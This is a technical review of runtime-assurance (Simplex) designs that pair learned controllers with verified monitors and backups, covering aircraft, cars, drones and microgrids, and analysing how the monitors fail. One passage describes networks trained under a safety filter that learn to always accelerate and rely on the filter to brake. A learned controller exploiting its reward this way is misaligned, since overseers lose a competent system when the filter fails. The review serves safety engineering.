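Berkane and colleagues use hysteresis to steer a robot past any number of non-overlapping ellipsoidal obstacles. Their controller stores its current mode, which is one of three. In the first mode, the robot heads straight for the target. In the other two, it slides round the nearby obstacle at a constant distance (in a metric that fits the obstacle's shape), towards one of two auxiliary points. With only one auxiliary point, the robot could come to rest on the opposite side of the obstacle, so the second provides an alternative. They prove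 that the robot never enters an obstacle and reaches the target from every permitted start, and that the controller cannot switch modes infinitely often in a finite time. The proof treats the robot as a point whose velocity is commanded directly, in two or more dimensions. They also tested the method in simulation.

Ancona and Bressan (2001), in *Flow Stability of Patchy Vector Fields and Robust Feedback Stabilization*, use a controller that does not store decisions. They cover the state space with overlapping patches, each with its own smooth law and a rank, and the highest-ranked patch at a given state determines the command. At the edge of each patch, its law drives the state strictly inward, so without errors the state can move only to patches of higher rank. They prove robustness to sensor errors with a small total variation, which is the sum of all the changes in the error over time.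 An error that jumps between −5 cm and +5 cm a hundred times has a total variation of about 10 m, so this result does not guarantee that the cart on the circle will avoid being trapped.

A control law can also depend on time. Sontag cites a result by Jean-Michel Coron that for plants such as the shopping cart, a continuous law k(t, x) can succeed where k(x) cannot. Time dependence doesn't help with a real obstacle, because a ring of starting states around the obstacle still can't shrink to the goal without crossing it. Adding random noise does help. *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds* (2026) combines a smooth law with noise that can dislodge the state from unwanted resting points, and obtains global stability in a probabilistic sense. A stored decision is a better fit for a backup controller whose guarantee has to hold in every run.

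### The left-or-right turn of the F-16

The 180-degree turn described earlier, which is the F-16's backup maneuver in Singletary and colleagues' blended controller, involves such a decision. The aircraft turns left or right "based on which direction results in a shorter turn", but the paper's theorems assume a locally Lipschitz backup law.

The paper omits the exact implementation but gives a controller that could achieve a similar result. This controller rolls the aircraft to a fixed bank angle φ*, reduces the bank as the heading ψ approaches its final value ψ*, and corrects errors in altitude and pitch. For a turn in one direction, its formula uses only operations that preserve Lipschitz continuity as long as the bank stays safely below 90 degrees, so it meets the theorem's assumption. The problem is the choice between the two directions, which also affects the backup set. The paper describes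 this set by h_b = ±(ψ − ψ*), where the sign depends on the side of the turn, and the theorem requires h_b to be locally Lipschitz too.

Singletary and colleagues do not state whether the computer chooses the turn direction once and stores it or chooses again at every update. Nor do they describe a holding time, a hysteresis margin or a rule for ties. They also leave unclear which turn counts as shorter. If ψ* is always 180 degrees from the current heading, both turns cover the same angle, and the choice must depend on something else, such as the current bank. If ψ* is a fixed heading directly away from the fence, the turns are equally long when the aircraft flies straight at the fence.

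The first geofence test started in this position, with the aircraft's heading perpendicular to the fence. The aircraft turned and stayed within the permitted area, so something broke the tie. A stored choice could have done it, but a slight bank or a small heading error would also have been enough.

An unresolved tie is more dangerous for an aircraft than for the cart, which can wait at the top of the circle without harm. If the backup alternated quickly between left and right, the roll commands would cancel and the aircraft would fly straight on. Blending would not prevent this, because near the fence it gives almost all the control to the backup. By the paper's formula, V²/(g tan φ*), the turn radius is about 2.4 km at 200 m/s and a bank of 60 degrees. Each second of alternation uses up 200 m of the distance left for the turn. Sensor errors are unlikely to sustain such a pattern, but the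 theorem does not rule it out for a discontinuous control law.

The invariance theorem would apply to the manoeuvre again if the computer stored its choice of turn. The designers could treat the left and right turns as two backup controllers, each with its own Lipschitz law, backup set and margin h_I. The theorem applies unchanged to each controller while it is selected. The computer may switch to the other only if the aircraft is also in that controller's recoverable set and that controller's margin is larger by more than sensor errors could explain. The aircraft then starts each period between switches in the selected backup's recoverable set and stays there until the next switch.

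## Where does the separation between verified and learned parts fail?

Storing the turn direction would bring the F-16's backup manoeuvre back within its theorem, but the theorem would still assume that the computer knows where the aircraft is and how it responds. The Simplex proof depends on similar assumptions. It can leave out the learned controller because the monitor checks every command, and this is justified only if all of the following hold:

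- The monitor knows the true state of the plant. This fails if a sensor drifts or a detector misses an obstacle.
- The model matches the plant. This fails on a wet road or after damage.
- The check finishes before the command takes effect. This fails if the computer is overloaded.
- The backup can act when the monitor calls on it. This fails if the brakes are broken.
- No single fault disables both the learned controller and the parts that guard against it. This fails if they share a sensor, a processor or a piece of faulty code.

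### A perfect backup with a wrong distance

Suppose the vehicle in the braking example is travelling at 20 m/s and is 43 m from the wall, but the monitor reads 50 m. With a period of 0.1 s, the monitor should stop full acceleration at any distance below 44.05 m, but it permits one more period of it. The vehicle is then travelling at 20.5 m/s and needs 42.025 m to stop, with only 40.975 m left. Even if the backup then brakes fully, the vehicle hits the wall at about 3.2 m/s. If the 7 m error persists, the monitor permits a second period of acceleration, and the collision speed rises to about 7.2 m/s.

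A good learned controller with its own correct reading would have braked even though the monitor did not intervene. If it shares the monitor's reading, the error that keeps the monitor from intervening can also keep the controller from braking.

If engineers know that the error never exceeds 7 m, they can restore the guarantee by adding a 7 m reserve to the limit, raising it from 44.05 m to 51.05 m. If the backup steers by the measured state, the reserve may also have to cover the growth of the error during the manoeuvre. But no reserve covers an obstacle that the perception software misses altogether. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian missing from the software's description of a scene, so that all later reasoning can be formally correct about the description but wrong about the actual street.

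GPS receivers can detect some errors by comparing redundant distance measurements from several satellites. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) counts this as a form of runtime assurance. Similarly, a vehicle whose two distance sensors read 43 m and 50 m could act on the smaller value. The comparison helps only if the sensors do not make the same mistake.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses the hazards of a proposed flight test in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. A safety filter corrects the network's commands to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a geofence. A separate envelope monitor hands control to a safety pilot if variables such as speed or angle of attack exceed their limits. The network,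 the filter and the envelope monitor all receive the same position reports. If the reports overstate the distance between the aircraft, the network may fly too close without the filter correcting it, and the envelope monitor wouldn't catch the error because it doesn't check that distance.

The analysis requires both aircraft to check the reports for unreasonable values. This would catch a position that jumps by a kilometre, but it could miss a plausible error of a few metres. The last protection is the safety pilot, who should be able to see the lead aircraft throughout the test, which takes place only in daylight and good visibility. An uncrewed aircraft would have no safety pilot on board.

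### A second detector for missed obstacles

Perception Simplex applies the Simplex idea to obstacle detection. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe it as the predecessor of their own design. A learned layer perceives the road and drives the car, while a safety layer looks for obstacles in lidar data (laser distance measurements) with a conventional clustering algorithm. This algorithm is guaranteed to find an obstacle at distance x if its height y satisfies

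y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. If the safety layer finds a critical obstacle that the learned layer has missed, it stops the car.

The car must therefore drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. If k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 m, the algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle 0.8 m tall from 60 m away. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² without delay can stop within that distance from speeds up to 24.5 m/s. For an obstacle 0.5 m tall, the distance falls to 30 m and the maximum safe speed to 17.3 m/s.

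The guarantee covers whether an obstacle exists, but not what it is. It also assumes that obstacles stand still or move away from the car, and that the sensors work. The two layers use different algorithms, but both rely on lidar in the car that Bansal and colleagues simulated, so a lidar failure could impair both.

### Letting the safety layer use a learned output

The safety layer in Perception Simplex has no lane information, so it may stop the car for an obstacle in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex reduces these stops by letting the two layers exchange information.

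When the safety layer rejects a command, it sends the learned layer the violated constraint and requests a new plan. If the new plan passes the check, the car follows it. Otherwise, the safety layer brakes. This exchange doesn't weaken the proof, because every command still has to pass the check or come from the safety layer.

The safety layer also uses the learned layer's estimate of the lane boundaries. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores obstacles further away.

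Bansal and colleagues tested the use of lane estimates in CARLA, a driving simulator. They simulated a missed obstacle by recording the learned layer's commands on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present. The table gives the results of 10 runs for each system in each scenario.

| Result in 10 runs | Learned layer alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
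| Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the car's lane: routes completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in a neighbouring lane: runs with a collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in a neighbouring lane: routes completed | 10 | 1 | 7 |

The protected cars completed no routes in the first scenario because each run ended when the car stopped. In the second, a completed route took about 15 s with either safety layer and 10.5 s without one. Bansal and colleagues tested replanning separately, in another simulator, where the car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. No experiment combined replanning with lane estimates.

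Synergistic Simplex keeps Perception Simplex's formal guarantee, which applies when obstacle detection is the only learned function that fails. But an error in its lane estimates can cause a crash that Perception Simplex would avoid. If the learned layer misses a wall ahead and the lane estimate wrongly places the wall in the next lane, Perception Simplex would still stop the car, but Synergistic Simplex would only release the throttle.

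Bansal and colleagues compare the risks when lane detection and obstacle detection both fail. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane error directly causes unsafe behaviour, f₂ the probability that the missed obstacle does so if nothing intervenes, and f₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the safety layer. The probability of unsafe behaviour is then

- f₁ with Perception Simplex,
- f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) with Synergistic Simplex,
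- f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁) without a safety layer.

For f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, the three systems' risks are 0.2, 0.56 and 0.92. Bansal and colleagues' theorem proves only that the risk with the safety layer lies between those of the other two systems, although they call the added risk marginal. If f₃ = 1, the safety layer gives no protection in this case.

The overall risk also depends on how often the two functions fail together. Bansal and colleagues count them as independent because neither function's output feeds into the other, but their failures may still be correlated. In the simulated car, a single end-to-end network produces both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so fog or glare could affect both at once. Bansal and colleagues prohibit the safety layer from using any learned function that feeds the obstacle detector, since one fault could then disable both detectors.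 Internal features shared by the lane and obstacle outputs could cause a similar problem.

Their defence is that a car with wrong lane estimates is unsafe anyway, because it may drift into oncoming traffic. This is convincing for a lasting error, but a brief one might hardly affect the steering and could still occur when the safety layer has to decide whether to brake. The experiments assumed correct lane estimates throughout, so they measured the benefit of cooperation but not this risk.

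### Proving safety despite perception errors

Engineers can include perception error in the proof if they can bound it. Standard Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the states from which a plant cannot avoid failure under the worst disturbances, but it assumes that the controller receives the plant's true state. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) removes this assumption for controllers whose design is already fixed. It treats the perception error as another worst-case disturbance.

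Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest failure state, with negative values inside the failure region. For each starting state, a computer calculates V, the lowest value of l that any permitted sequence of errors and disturbances can cause within the time horizon. It works backwards from the end of the horizon and at each step picks the error that reduces V fastest. If V is positive, no permitted error can make the plant fail from that state within the horizon.

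One example is an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s that must stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline. A neural network estimates its sideways position and heading from camera images, and a formula with two gains turns the estimates into a steering command. Lin and colleagues took the error bounds from tests on simulated images. Starting on the centreline, the aircraft is provably safe for 20 s with bounds that cover 99.68% of the observed errors. With bounds that cover 99.7%, the proof fails for the original gains but succeeds for some others.

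These percentages are shares of individual images, not probabilities of a safe run. At 99.68% coverage, about one image in 300 has an error outside the bounds. If the camera took ten images per second and the errors were independent, almost half of all 20-second runs would include such an image. A single large error would probably not take the aircraft off the runway, but the proof would no longer cover the run. Unfamiliar weather could cause larger errors than any in the test images.

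In another example, a rover drives at 1 m/s in the dark, and its position error can grow by 0.1 m per second in each direction. Turning on the headlights resets the error to zero but uses energy. Lin and colleagues calculate how long the rover can safely drive from each state before it needs the lights, which act as a backup for perception. They do this for a predictive controller and for a neural network that imitates it, which needs the lights slightly earlier. Random testing of the predictive controller was less reliable, missing many states from which a collision was possible even with 10,000 simulated runs from each state on a grid.

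The grid makes the method require a lot of computation for plants with many state variables. The rover has three state variables. With time as a fourth dimension and 100 points along each dimension, the grid has 100 million points. Bounding the commands over this grid took about 30 minutes on a graphics processor.

A backup law is also a fixed controller, so the same calculation could give a recoverable set that allows for bounded perception errors. The monitor would still have to allow for its own error when testing whether the plant is in that set.

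### Wrong models and late checks

A wrong model can make both the monitor and the backup fail, because engineers use the same equations to derive the recoverable set and to prove the backup safe. Suppose the equations use a braking rate of 5 m/s², but on a wet road the brakes manage only 3 m/s². The monitor permits full acceleration 44.05 m from the wall, which leaves the vehicle 42.025 m away and moving at 20.5 m/s. The backup then brakes when the dry-road proof requires, but the vehicle still hits the wall at about 13 m/s. The monitor could detect that the vehicle is slowing less than predicted, but by then it would be too late to stop. Gentle braking earlier in the journey might not reveal the problem, because poor grip mainly limits hard braking.

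Late computation can also cause a collision. Suppose the monitor correctly permits acceleration at 44.05 m but misses its next deadline, and the computer repeats the previous command. The vehicle then has 39.95 m left at 21 m/s, needs 44.1 m to stop, and hits the wall at about 6.4 m/s. Sending the backup command whenever a check is late is safer, much as the Black-Box Simplex design falls back on its stored sequence, but this helps only if the component that applies the rule still works.

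Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, include the monitoring period in machine-checked proofs of Simplex designs for drones. In one example, two drones fly towards each other at speeds of up to V_max. The backup moves one of them sideways with acceleration A until it is a distance D to the side. If the monitor checks at least every τ seconds, it has to switch to the backup unless the drones are more than

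D + 2V_max(τ + √(2D/A))

apart. With D = 50 m, A = 4 m/s² and V_max = 20 m/s, the sideways move takes 5 s. The drones must be 254 m apart if τ = 0.1 s and 290 m apart if τ = 1 s.

In another example, one drone follows another and brakes if it gets too close. Work on the proof revealed that the monitoring period needed an upper limit. However, the switching condition printed in the paper appears to be wrong. With speeds between 10 and 20 m/s, braking at 5 m/s² and a check every 0.1 s, the condition requires a gap of 9.975 m beyond the minimum separation. The follower needs 11 m, because it can close 1 m before the next check and 10 m while braking. The printed formula assumes the follower is already braking before that check. The machine-checked version may differ, but a monitor programmed from the printed formula would switch too late.

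A monitor can't check every property that engineers have verified. Zheng and colleagues note that some depend on future behaviour or on physical states that no sensor measures, while others take too long to evaluate.

### When the backup cannot take over

A correct override has no effect if the brakes fail, and Bansal and colleagues point out that Perception Simplex assumes they work. The backup also needs to start from a recoverable state. In the formation-flight test, the crew may have to change the geofence during the flight, which could leave the aircraft outside the recoverable set even though its motion hasn't changed. In their hazard analysis, Hobbs and colleagues therefore call for a check that the aircraft starts far enough from the geofence and the lead aircraft. They also assume that the safety pilot is flying whenever the geofence changes.

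The filter and the envelope monitor can interfere with each other. If the filter turns sharply to avoid a collision, it may exceed one of the monitor's limits. The monitor would then disconnect both the filter and the network and hand control to the pilot mid-manoeuvre. The filter therefore has to stay within those limits, but the analysis does not determine how much buffer it needs.

If the filter detects a fault that prevents it from protecting the aircraft, it sends an error signal that switches control to the pilot. A filter that keeps sending wrong commands without detecting a fault is more dangerous. If the network and the monitor share a computer, the network could delay the monitor by taking too much processor time, and a power failure could stop both.

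### Networks that depend on their filter

A safety filter can also affect what a network learns. Suppose a network is learning to drive quickly towards the wall and stop in front of it, while a filter corrects its commands. If the reward depends only on the vehicle's motion, a network that always commands full acceleration can score as well as one that brakes at the right moment, because the filter brakes for it. Without the filter, the network that always accelerates would drive into the wall.

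The formal guarantee is unaffected because it holds for any commands. But if the filter fails, the vehicle no longer has a competent network to protect it. The pendulum networks that Phan and colleagues trained on corrected commands showed that they depended on correction as soon as they ran alone.

Suppose a filter is unavailable in one run out of 10,000, and the network alone would give an unrecoverable command in 8 runs out of 1,000, as with the retrained rover. If the two failures are independent, they coincide in about 8 runs out of 10 million. A network that always needs the filter would fail in one run out of 10,000, more than 100 times as often.

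The proposed formation-flight test would evaluate networks trained with and without the filter. To find out whether a network depends on the filter, engineers would also have to run each network with the filter switched off, which they can do safely in simulation. The plan also includes separate tests of the filter with a scripted controller in place of the network, which is useful because a cautious network might rarely require the filter to intervene.

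### When the learned controller has the better model

After a fault, an adaptive network can have a more accurate model of the plant than the verified part does. In the earlier example, the plant is dx/dt = x + u and the backup law is u = −3x. If a fault reverses the actuator, the plant becomes dx/dt = x − u, and the backup now gives dx/dt = 4x, which drives the state away from the target. A learned controller that has identified the fault would command u = 3x, which gives dx/dt = −2x and brings the state back. But a monitor that still uses the original model predicts that this command would make the state grow, so it rejects the command and switches to the backup, which does make the state grow.

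An adaptive controller may also have to leave the nominal envelope briefly, because it identifies a fault by observing the effects of its own commands. A recovery deadline like the one for Shojaei's spacecraft gives it time to do this, but doesn't correct the monitor's model.

Engineers could let the monitor use the model that the network has inferred. The safety check would then take a learned estimate as input, as in Synergistic Simplex, and a wrong estimate could mislead both the verified and the learned parts. Alternatively, engineers could prepare a verified backup for each fault they foresee and use a separate, simpler test to identify the fault. This would keep the learned model out of the safety check, but it would work only for the foreseen faults.

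### What aviation guidance requires

Brat and Pai wrote preliminary recommendations for NASA to inform the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and industry standards, but these are not certification rules. Their general principle is that runtime assurance needs an assurance level that matches the risk it is meant to control and is never lower than that of the system it monitors. For system design, they refer to the FAA's 1988 advisory circular on fail-safe principles.

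The table sets their main requirements beside failures that could remain.

| Assumption | What Brat and Pai recommend | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True state estimate | The monitor confirms that its inputs are valid and trusted | A plausible but wrong distance, or a missed obstacle |
| Correct model | Engineers verify that the operating conditions assumed for the monitor and the backup match the real ones | Conditions that nobody foresaw |
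| Timely computation | The monitor detects an impending violation early enough for the backup to preserve safety | An error in the calculation of "early enough" |
| Available backup | The backup is safe from any viable state and covers all foreseeable conditions | Damage that changes how the plant responds |
| Independence | Conditions that cause the monitored system to fail do not disable the monitor or the backup | Separate programs that make the same mistake |

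Brat and Pai compare their recommendations with ASTM F3269-21, a 2021 industry standard for using runtime assurance to bound the behaviour of complex aircraft functions. Several of its requirements are similar. An input manager must supply assured data to the monitor, the recovery function must be available when the monitor selects it, and the system must always have exactly one source of output. Designers must also address delays and disturbances caused by switching.

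The standard's architecture gives the monitor only trusted inputs, a restriction that would be hard to reconcile with the learned lane estimates in Synergistic Simplex. Brat and Pai's general scheme sometimes allows untrusted inputs, depending on the application and its risks. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that safety certification standards prohibit a safety layer from using unverifiable learned information, but offer their theorem as a reason to permit exceptions.

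The two documents also differ on the learned controller. The ASTM standard supports runtime assurance for functions that have not gone through the usual development process, although it warns against using runtime assurance to make up for poor design. Brat and Pai want the primary function to meet the usual obligations anyway, so that it provides a further layer of protection. The fact that some networks depend on their filters supports this stricter view. But Brat and Pai do not explicitly require engineers to test the primary function with runtime assurance switched off, and they acknowledge that machine learning raises assurance problems that runtime assurance has not solved.

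None of their recommendations covers whether the backup law is continuous or its trajectories are unique. The two closest recommendations are that the backup must be safe from any viable state and that switching must not cause instability. An unresolved tie between turning left and turning right could violate the first, but engineers would find the problem only if their verification included the states where the tie occurs.

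## What have flight, driving and power-grid tests shown?

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues, with the US Air Force Test Pilot School, tested the blended controller and its 180-degree backup turn on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 used to test experimental flight software. The jet completed all 14 test points over five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California, and the team knows of no earlier flight of a barrier-function controller on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. An earlier version of the controller had stopped a quadrotor flying at over 100 km/h before it crossed a geofence. Andrew Singletary heads 3Laws, a company that develops similar safety technology for robots, so he has a commercial interest in the outcome of the jet tests.

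A human pilot supplied the commands in every test, and the team asked the pilot to try to break the limits. The X-62 can also fly under an AI pilot, and the blending formula is the same for both, but the team did not test an AI pilot with the filter. The flights therefore provide evidence about how the filter and the backup perform when a pilot deliberately tries to break the limits, but not about how well a learned controller would fly with them.

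### How the model simplifies the jet

The model describes the aircraft with eight numbers: its roll, pitch and heading angles, its position north and east, its altitude, its roll rate and its load factor. The load factor is the force that the pilot feels, in multiples of normal weight (1 g in level flight). The two commands are a roll rate and a load factor. The model treats the aircraft as a point mass that always flies exactly where its nose points, and it leaves out wind and changes in airspeed. It also assumes that the load factor N follows its command u with a simple lag,

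dN/dt = (u − N)/τ,

where τ is a time constant.

Under this equation, N always moves towards u and slows down as it gets closer, so it never overshoots. The computer therefore only had to keep the command between 0.2 and 4 g to keep the load in that range, and it needed no backup manoeuvre. In the test, the pilot pulled hard on the stick, requesting far more than 4 g. The computer's command stayed within the limit, but the measured load exceeded it by a fraction of a g. Singletary and colleagues explain that the real actuators respond in a more complicated way than the equation assumes. They suggest limiting the command more tightly or using a better actuator model.

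The overshoot was harmless, but it is a clear case of a correct proof about an inaccurate model.

### Pushing against the limits

In the altitude test, the aircraft started just under 21,000 ft and had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 ft. The pilot tried to push through the ceiling and later through the floor, and the aircraft stayed within both limits. The backup's weight was always below 1, so the pilot kept some control, and the weight fell quickly when the pilot turned away from a limit. Under the blending formula, the weight reaches 1 only at the edge of the recoverable set, so the aircraft never reached the edge that the controller had computed. The invariance proof depends on how the controller behaves at that edge. Singletary and colleagues acknowledge that the controller intervened relatively far from the floor.

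While the pilot kept pushing against a limit, the aircraft bobbed gently as the weight fluctuated. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the aircraft stays in the set. A steeper weight or a stronger backup manoeuvre could reduce the motion, but the team preferred to leave the pilot more control.

The geofence test came closer to the edge of the recoverable set. The pilot flew straight at the fence, and after about 25 seconds the controller began banking the aircraft to bring it parallel to the boundary. The pilot then rolled aggressively towards the fence for roughly 25 seconds, but the backup's weight stayed close to 1 and the aircraft did not cross.

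Later tests combined the limits. In one, the pilot descended with the nose about five degrees down, so that the aircraft would reach the fence and the altitude floor at about the same time. The controller banked to about 60 degrees and commanded between 1 and 3 g, which kept the aircraft clear of both. In another, with the 4 g limit also active, it banked to 75 degrees. A level turn at a bank angle φ needs a load factor of 1/cos φ, which is 2 g at 60 degrees and 3.86 g at 75 degrees, so the steeper bank left only 0.14 g for correcting a loss of height. In the longest test, the pilot repeatedly tried to break the limits for ten minutes. The aircraft did not cross the fence or the floor, but the measured load again slightly exceeded its limit.

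### Which assumptions the flights checked

These flights tested the blended-controller theorem's conclusion more directly than its assumptions. For example, the successful turns don't show whether the unpublished backup code is locally Lipschitz when a left and a right turn are equally long.

The theorem also needs a backup set that lies within all the limits and that the backup never leaves. Singletary and colleagues give an example that checks only whether the aircraft has finished turning away from the fence. An aircraft could meet this condition while still descending and later go through the floor, so a proof would need a stricter set.

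Singletary and colleagues point to research that extends guarantees from simplified models to real drones and legged robots, and argue that the same theory may apply to the jet. That would require a bound on the jet's error in following its commands, and the load overshoots show that this error isn't zero. The researchers also report rapid losses of speed in some tests and suggest limiting pitch and angle of attack in future. A slow aircraft may be unable to generate the lift for a steep level turn, but in the model, the load factor follows its command at any speed.

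### Auto GCAS and its human pilots

Fighter jets probably have the longest operational record of switching to a backup. Their Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's trajectory with the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it rolls the aircraft to wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. *Fruits of Labor*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes an F-16 pilot who lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre and survived because the system rolled the aircraft upright.

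The monitor must not act too early either, because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. In a 2019 test, an F-35C flew low through West Virginia to confirm that the software gave no false warnings (Castrejon, 2023, *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*). The pilot can also override the system (Defence Blog).

Before the system entered service, the US Air Force estimated that flying into terrain caused 75% of F-16 fatalities and 26% of aircraft losses, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force began installing the system across its F-16 fleet in 2013. An early count in the same magazine credited it with saving four pilots. By May 2020, the system was on more than 600 F-16s, and Lockheed Martin, which helped develop it, claimed it had saved 10 pilots and 9 aircraft. In 2023, the Air Force Research Laboratory put the total at 13 lives and 12 aircraft, Castrejon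 reports. Lockheed Martin gave the same numbers as a minimum when it announced a contract for Israeli F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The US Navy also plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

These figures are strong evidence that a simple backup can prevent crashes in service, with real sensors and real terrain. They count only saves, so they don't give a success rate, which would also require the number of crashes that the system should have prevented but didn't. The figures also don't show how the software chooses a direction when an aircraft is exactly upside down and would have to roll equally far to the left or right.

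Some of this evidence applies to learned controllers, because the monitor and backup have the same task whether a network or an unconscious pilot put the aircraft in a given state. But a record with human pilots can't rule out that a network will reach states those pilots rarely do, or that it will learn to rely on the recovery if the system is active during training.

### Learned pilots in the air

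Several projects have since flown learned controllers on fighter jets, usually with a human as the backup. Aerospace America describes Have Remy, a US Air Force project in which AI agents flew the X-62 to evade simulated missiles. Lockheed Martin trained dozens of agents in simplified simulations with randomised conditions, to make them adapt to differences between simulation and reality. At least five agents flew in about six live flights in autumn 2025. The crew took over if an agent exceeded the safety parameters.

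Experience with human pilots may not transfer to learned controllers. One agent, for example, turned left by banking right and pushing the nose away, and the negative g lifted the crew out of their seats. A backup designed for ordinary turns might have to recover from an unusual state after such a manoeuvre.

Castrejon describes the monitor on the X-62 and on a Learjet the school also uses. It sets limits somewhat inside what the aircraft can do and hands control to a human if the AI crosses them. This is a switching design, but because the backup is a human, it has no control law that could be proved safe or continuous. The human also takes time to react. If a pilot needs two seconds to take over at 200 m/s, the aircraft travels 400 m before the recovery begins.

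In 2026, the X-62 moved from simulated to live sensor data. Lockheed Martin claims 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a real T-38 jet in eight flights (*Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept*, 2026). A human safety pilot was on board for all of them, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*. The intercepts are evidence about the agent's ability to do its task. They would be better evidence about runtime assurance if the company also reported how often the agent approached a limit and what happened next.

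A parallel project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by its users. The Test Pilot School announced the work in a statement in EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Such rules could replace part of the human backup, but they are useful only if they can still bring the aircraft to safety when they engage.

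The VENOM programme has put AI pilots into other modified F-16s. The Debrief's *After Surviving a Dogfight in a Test Aircraft, DARPA’s VENOM AI-Controlled Pilot* relays an account of the successful flights from DARPA, the US defence research agency. The human pilot on board can return to the conventional controls with one switch. The switch protects the crew during testing, but it isn't an automatic monitor.

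*Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025) describes the defence company Shield AI's own tests of a system that sits between its Hivemind autonomy software and the flight controls and can intervene automatically. In June 2025, the system flew on a Cessna 170 and issued "Pull Up" alerts for simulated terrain. In August, Hivemind steered a small remote-control aircraft towards simulated terrain, and the system intervened to prevent an impact. A November test on a Bearhawk 5 added four scenarios with air traffic and a fifth in which the aircraft had to turn and climb between traffic and terrain.

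The August test is the closest of these flights to a hybrid controller, because software made the unsafe plan and other software corrected it. But Logan calls Hivemind "AI-enabled" without saying whether a neural network produced that plan, and doesn't give the number of trials or a theorem for the backup. The company aims to comply with the ASTM runtime assurance standard, which is different from proving that the recoverable set is invariant.

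### A stall-recovery controller on flight hardware

An older design, from 2021, did have a formal backup. It paired a neural network with a linear-quadratic regulator to control a fixed-wing aircraft. The engineers wanted the network to fly and learn for as long as possible without causing an unrecoverable stall. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.

Experts defined a safe zone from earlier flights in which no problems had occurred. The engineers then enlarged it by adding states from which the regulator could return to the zone within a time T. They found these states by running the linear equations backwards from the safe zone and keeping the results at regular time steps. Leaving out the times between steps made the enlarged zone smaller than it could have been, so the error was on the safe side.

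The simulation ran on the aircraft's own computers. The network rarely proposed an unsafe command on ordinary routes, so the engineers used a route with sharp turns to trigger the monitor. They tried four values of T from 0.05 to 0.35, and the network stayed in control for longer as T increased. At T = 0.35, the network flew the aircraft between samples 1,500 and 3,000, where the regulator was still needed at T = 0.25.

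The regulator and the aircraft model in this proof are both linear, so continuity is not a problem. The assumption about the safe zone is less secure. The zone is a set of limits on individual state variables, and even a stable control law can take the state outside such limits, as it did with the cart that overshot its docking mark. A linear model is also least reliable near a stall, where lift changes abruptly.

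Delays on the hardware also meant that the monitor sometimes checked a state the aircraft had already left, so the engineers rewrote the Python software in C++ and ran parts of it in parallel. The low-cost sensors couldn't directly measure the angle of attack, which determines whether the aircraft stalls. The program estimated it with a Kalman filter, which combines a model with sensor readings, but the estimate could quickly become wrong when the aircraft was far from steady flight, which was when the monitor needed it.

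### A neural voltage controller under attack

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) applied the same architecture to a microgrid, a small power network that can run with or without the main grid. A neural network controlled the voltage from a set of solar panels, and that voltage had to stay within 3% of 480 volts. The backup was a droop controller, a standard type that adjusts voltage and frequency in proportion to changes in power.

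Damare and colleagues used numerical optimisation to find a polynomial barrier function h for the backup. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the monitor checks the network's command as follows:

1. It calculates h and several of its time derivatives under the proposed command.
2. It uses them to predict h at the end of the period with a Taylor polynomial.
3. It subtracts a bound on the prediction error.
4. It switches to the backup if the result is zero or negative, or if the state is too close to the edge of the region where the error bound is valid.

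This takes much less computation than finding all reachable states. The derivatives require a smooth plant and a smooth h, but the network can be discontinuous, as in other Simplex designs. The backup's dynamics are polynomial after an exact change of variables, so the model also meets the local Lipschitz condition.

However, the proof as printed has a gap, because it treats the predicted value at the end of the period as a lower limit for the whole period. If h followed 1 − 5s + 5s², with s running from 0 to 1 over the period, it would equal 1 at both ends but −0.25 in the middle. Such a dip is unlikely within 3.2 milliseconds, and a monitor could rule it out by checking the lowest point of the polynomial. Damare and colleagues also calculated the error bound with a local optimiser, which can miss the largest error.

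They tested three configurations on an industry-standard power simulator. The settling times are averages over 100 runs.

| | Solar, connected to the main grid | Solar and diesel, isolated | Solar, diesel and battery, isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling time with the network | 67.5 ms | 76.8 ms | 81.1 ms |
| Settling time with the backup | 102.3 ms | 108.8 ms | 115.7 ms |
| Adversarial states found from 100,000 starts | 8 | 6 | 5 |
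| Largest voltage difference between model and simulator | 0.08% | 0.10% | 0.21% |

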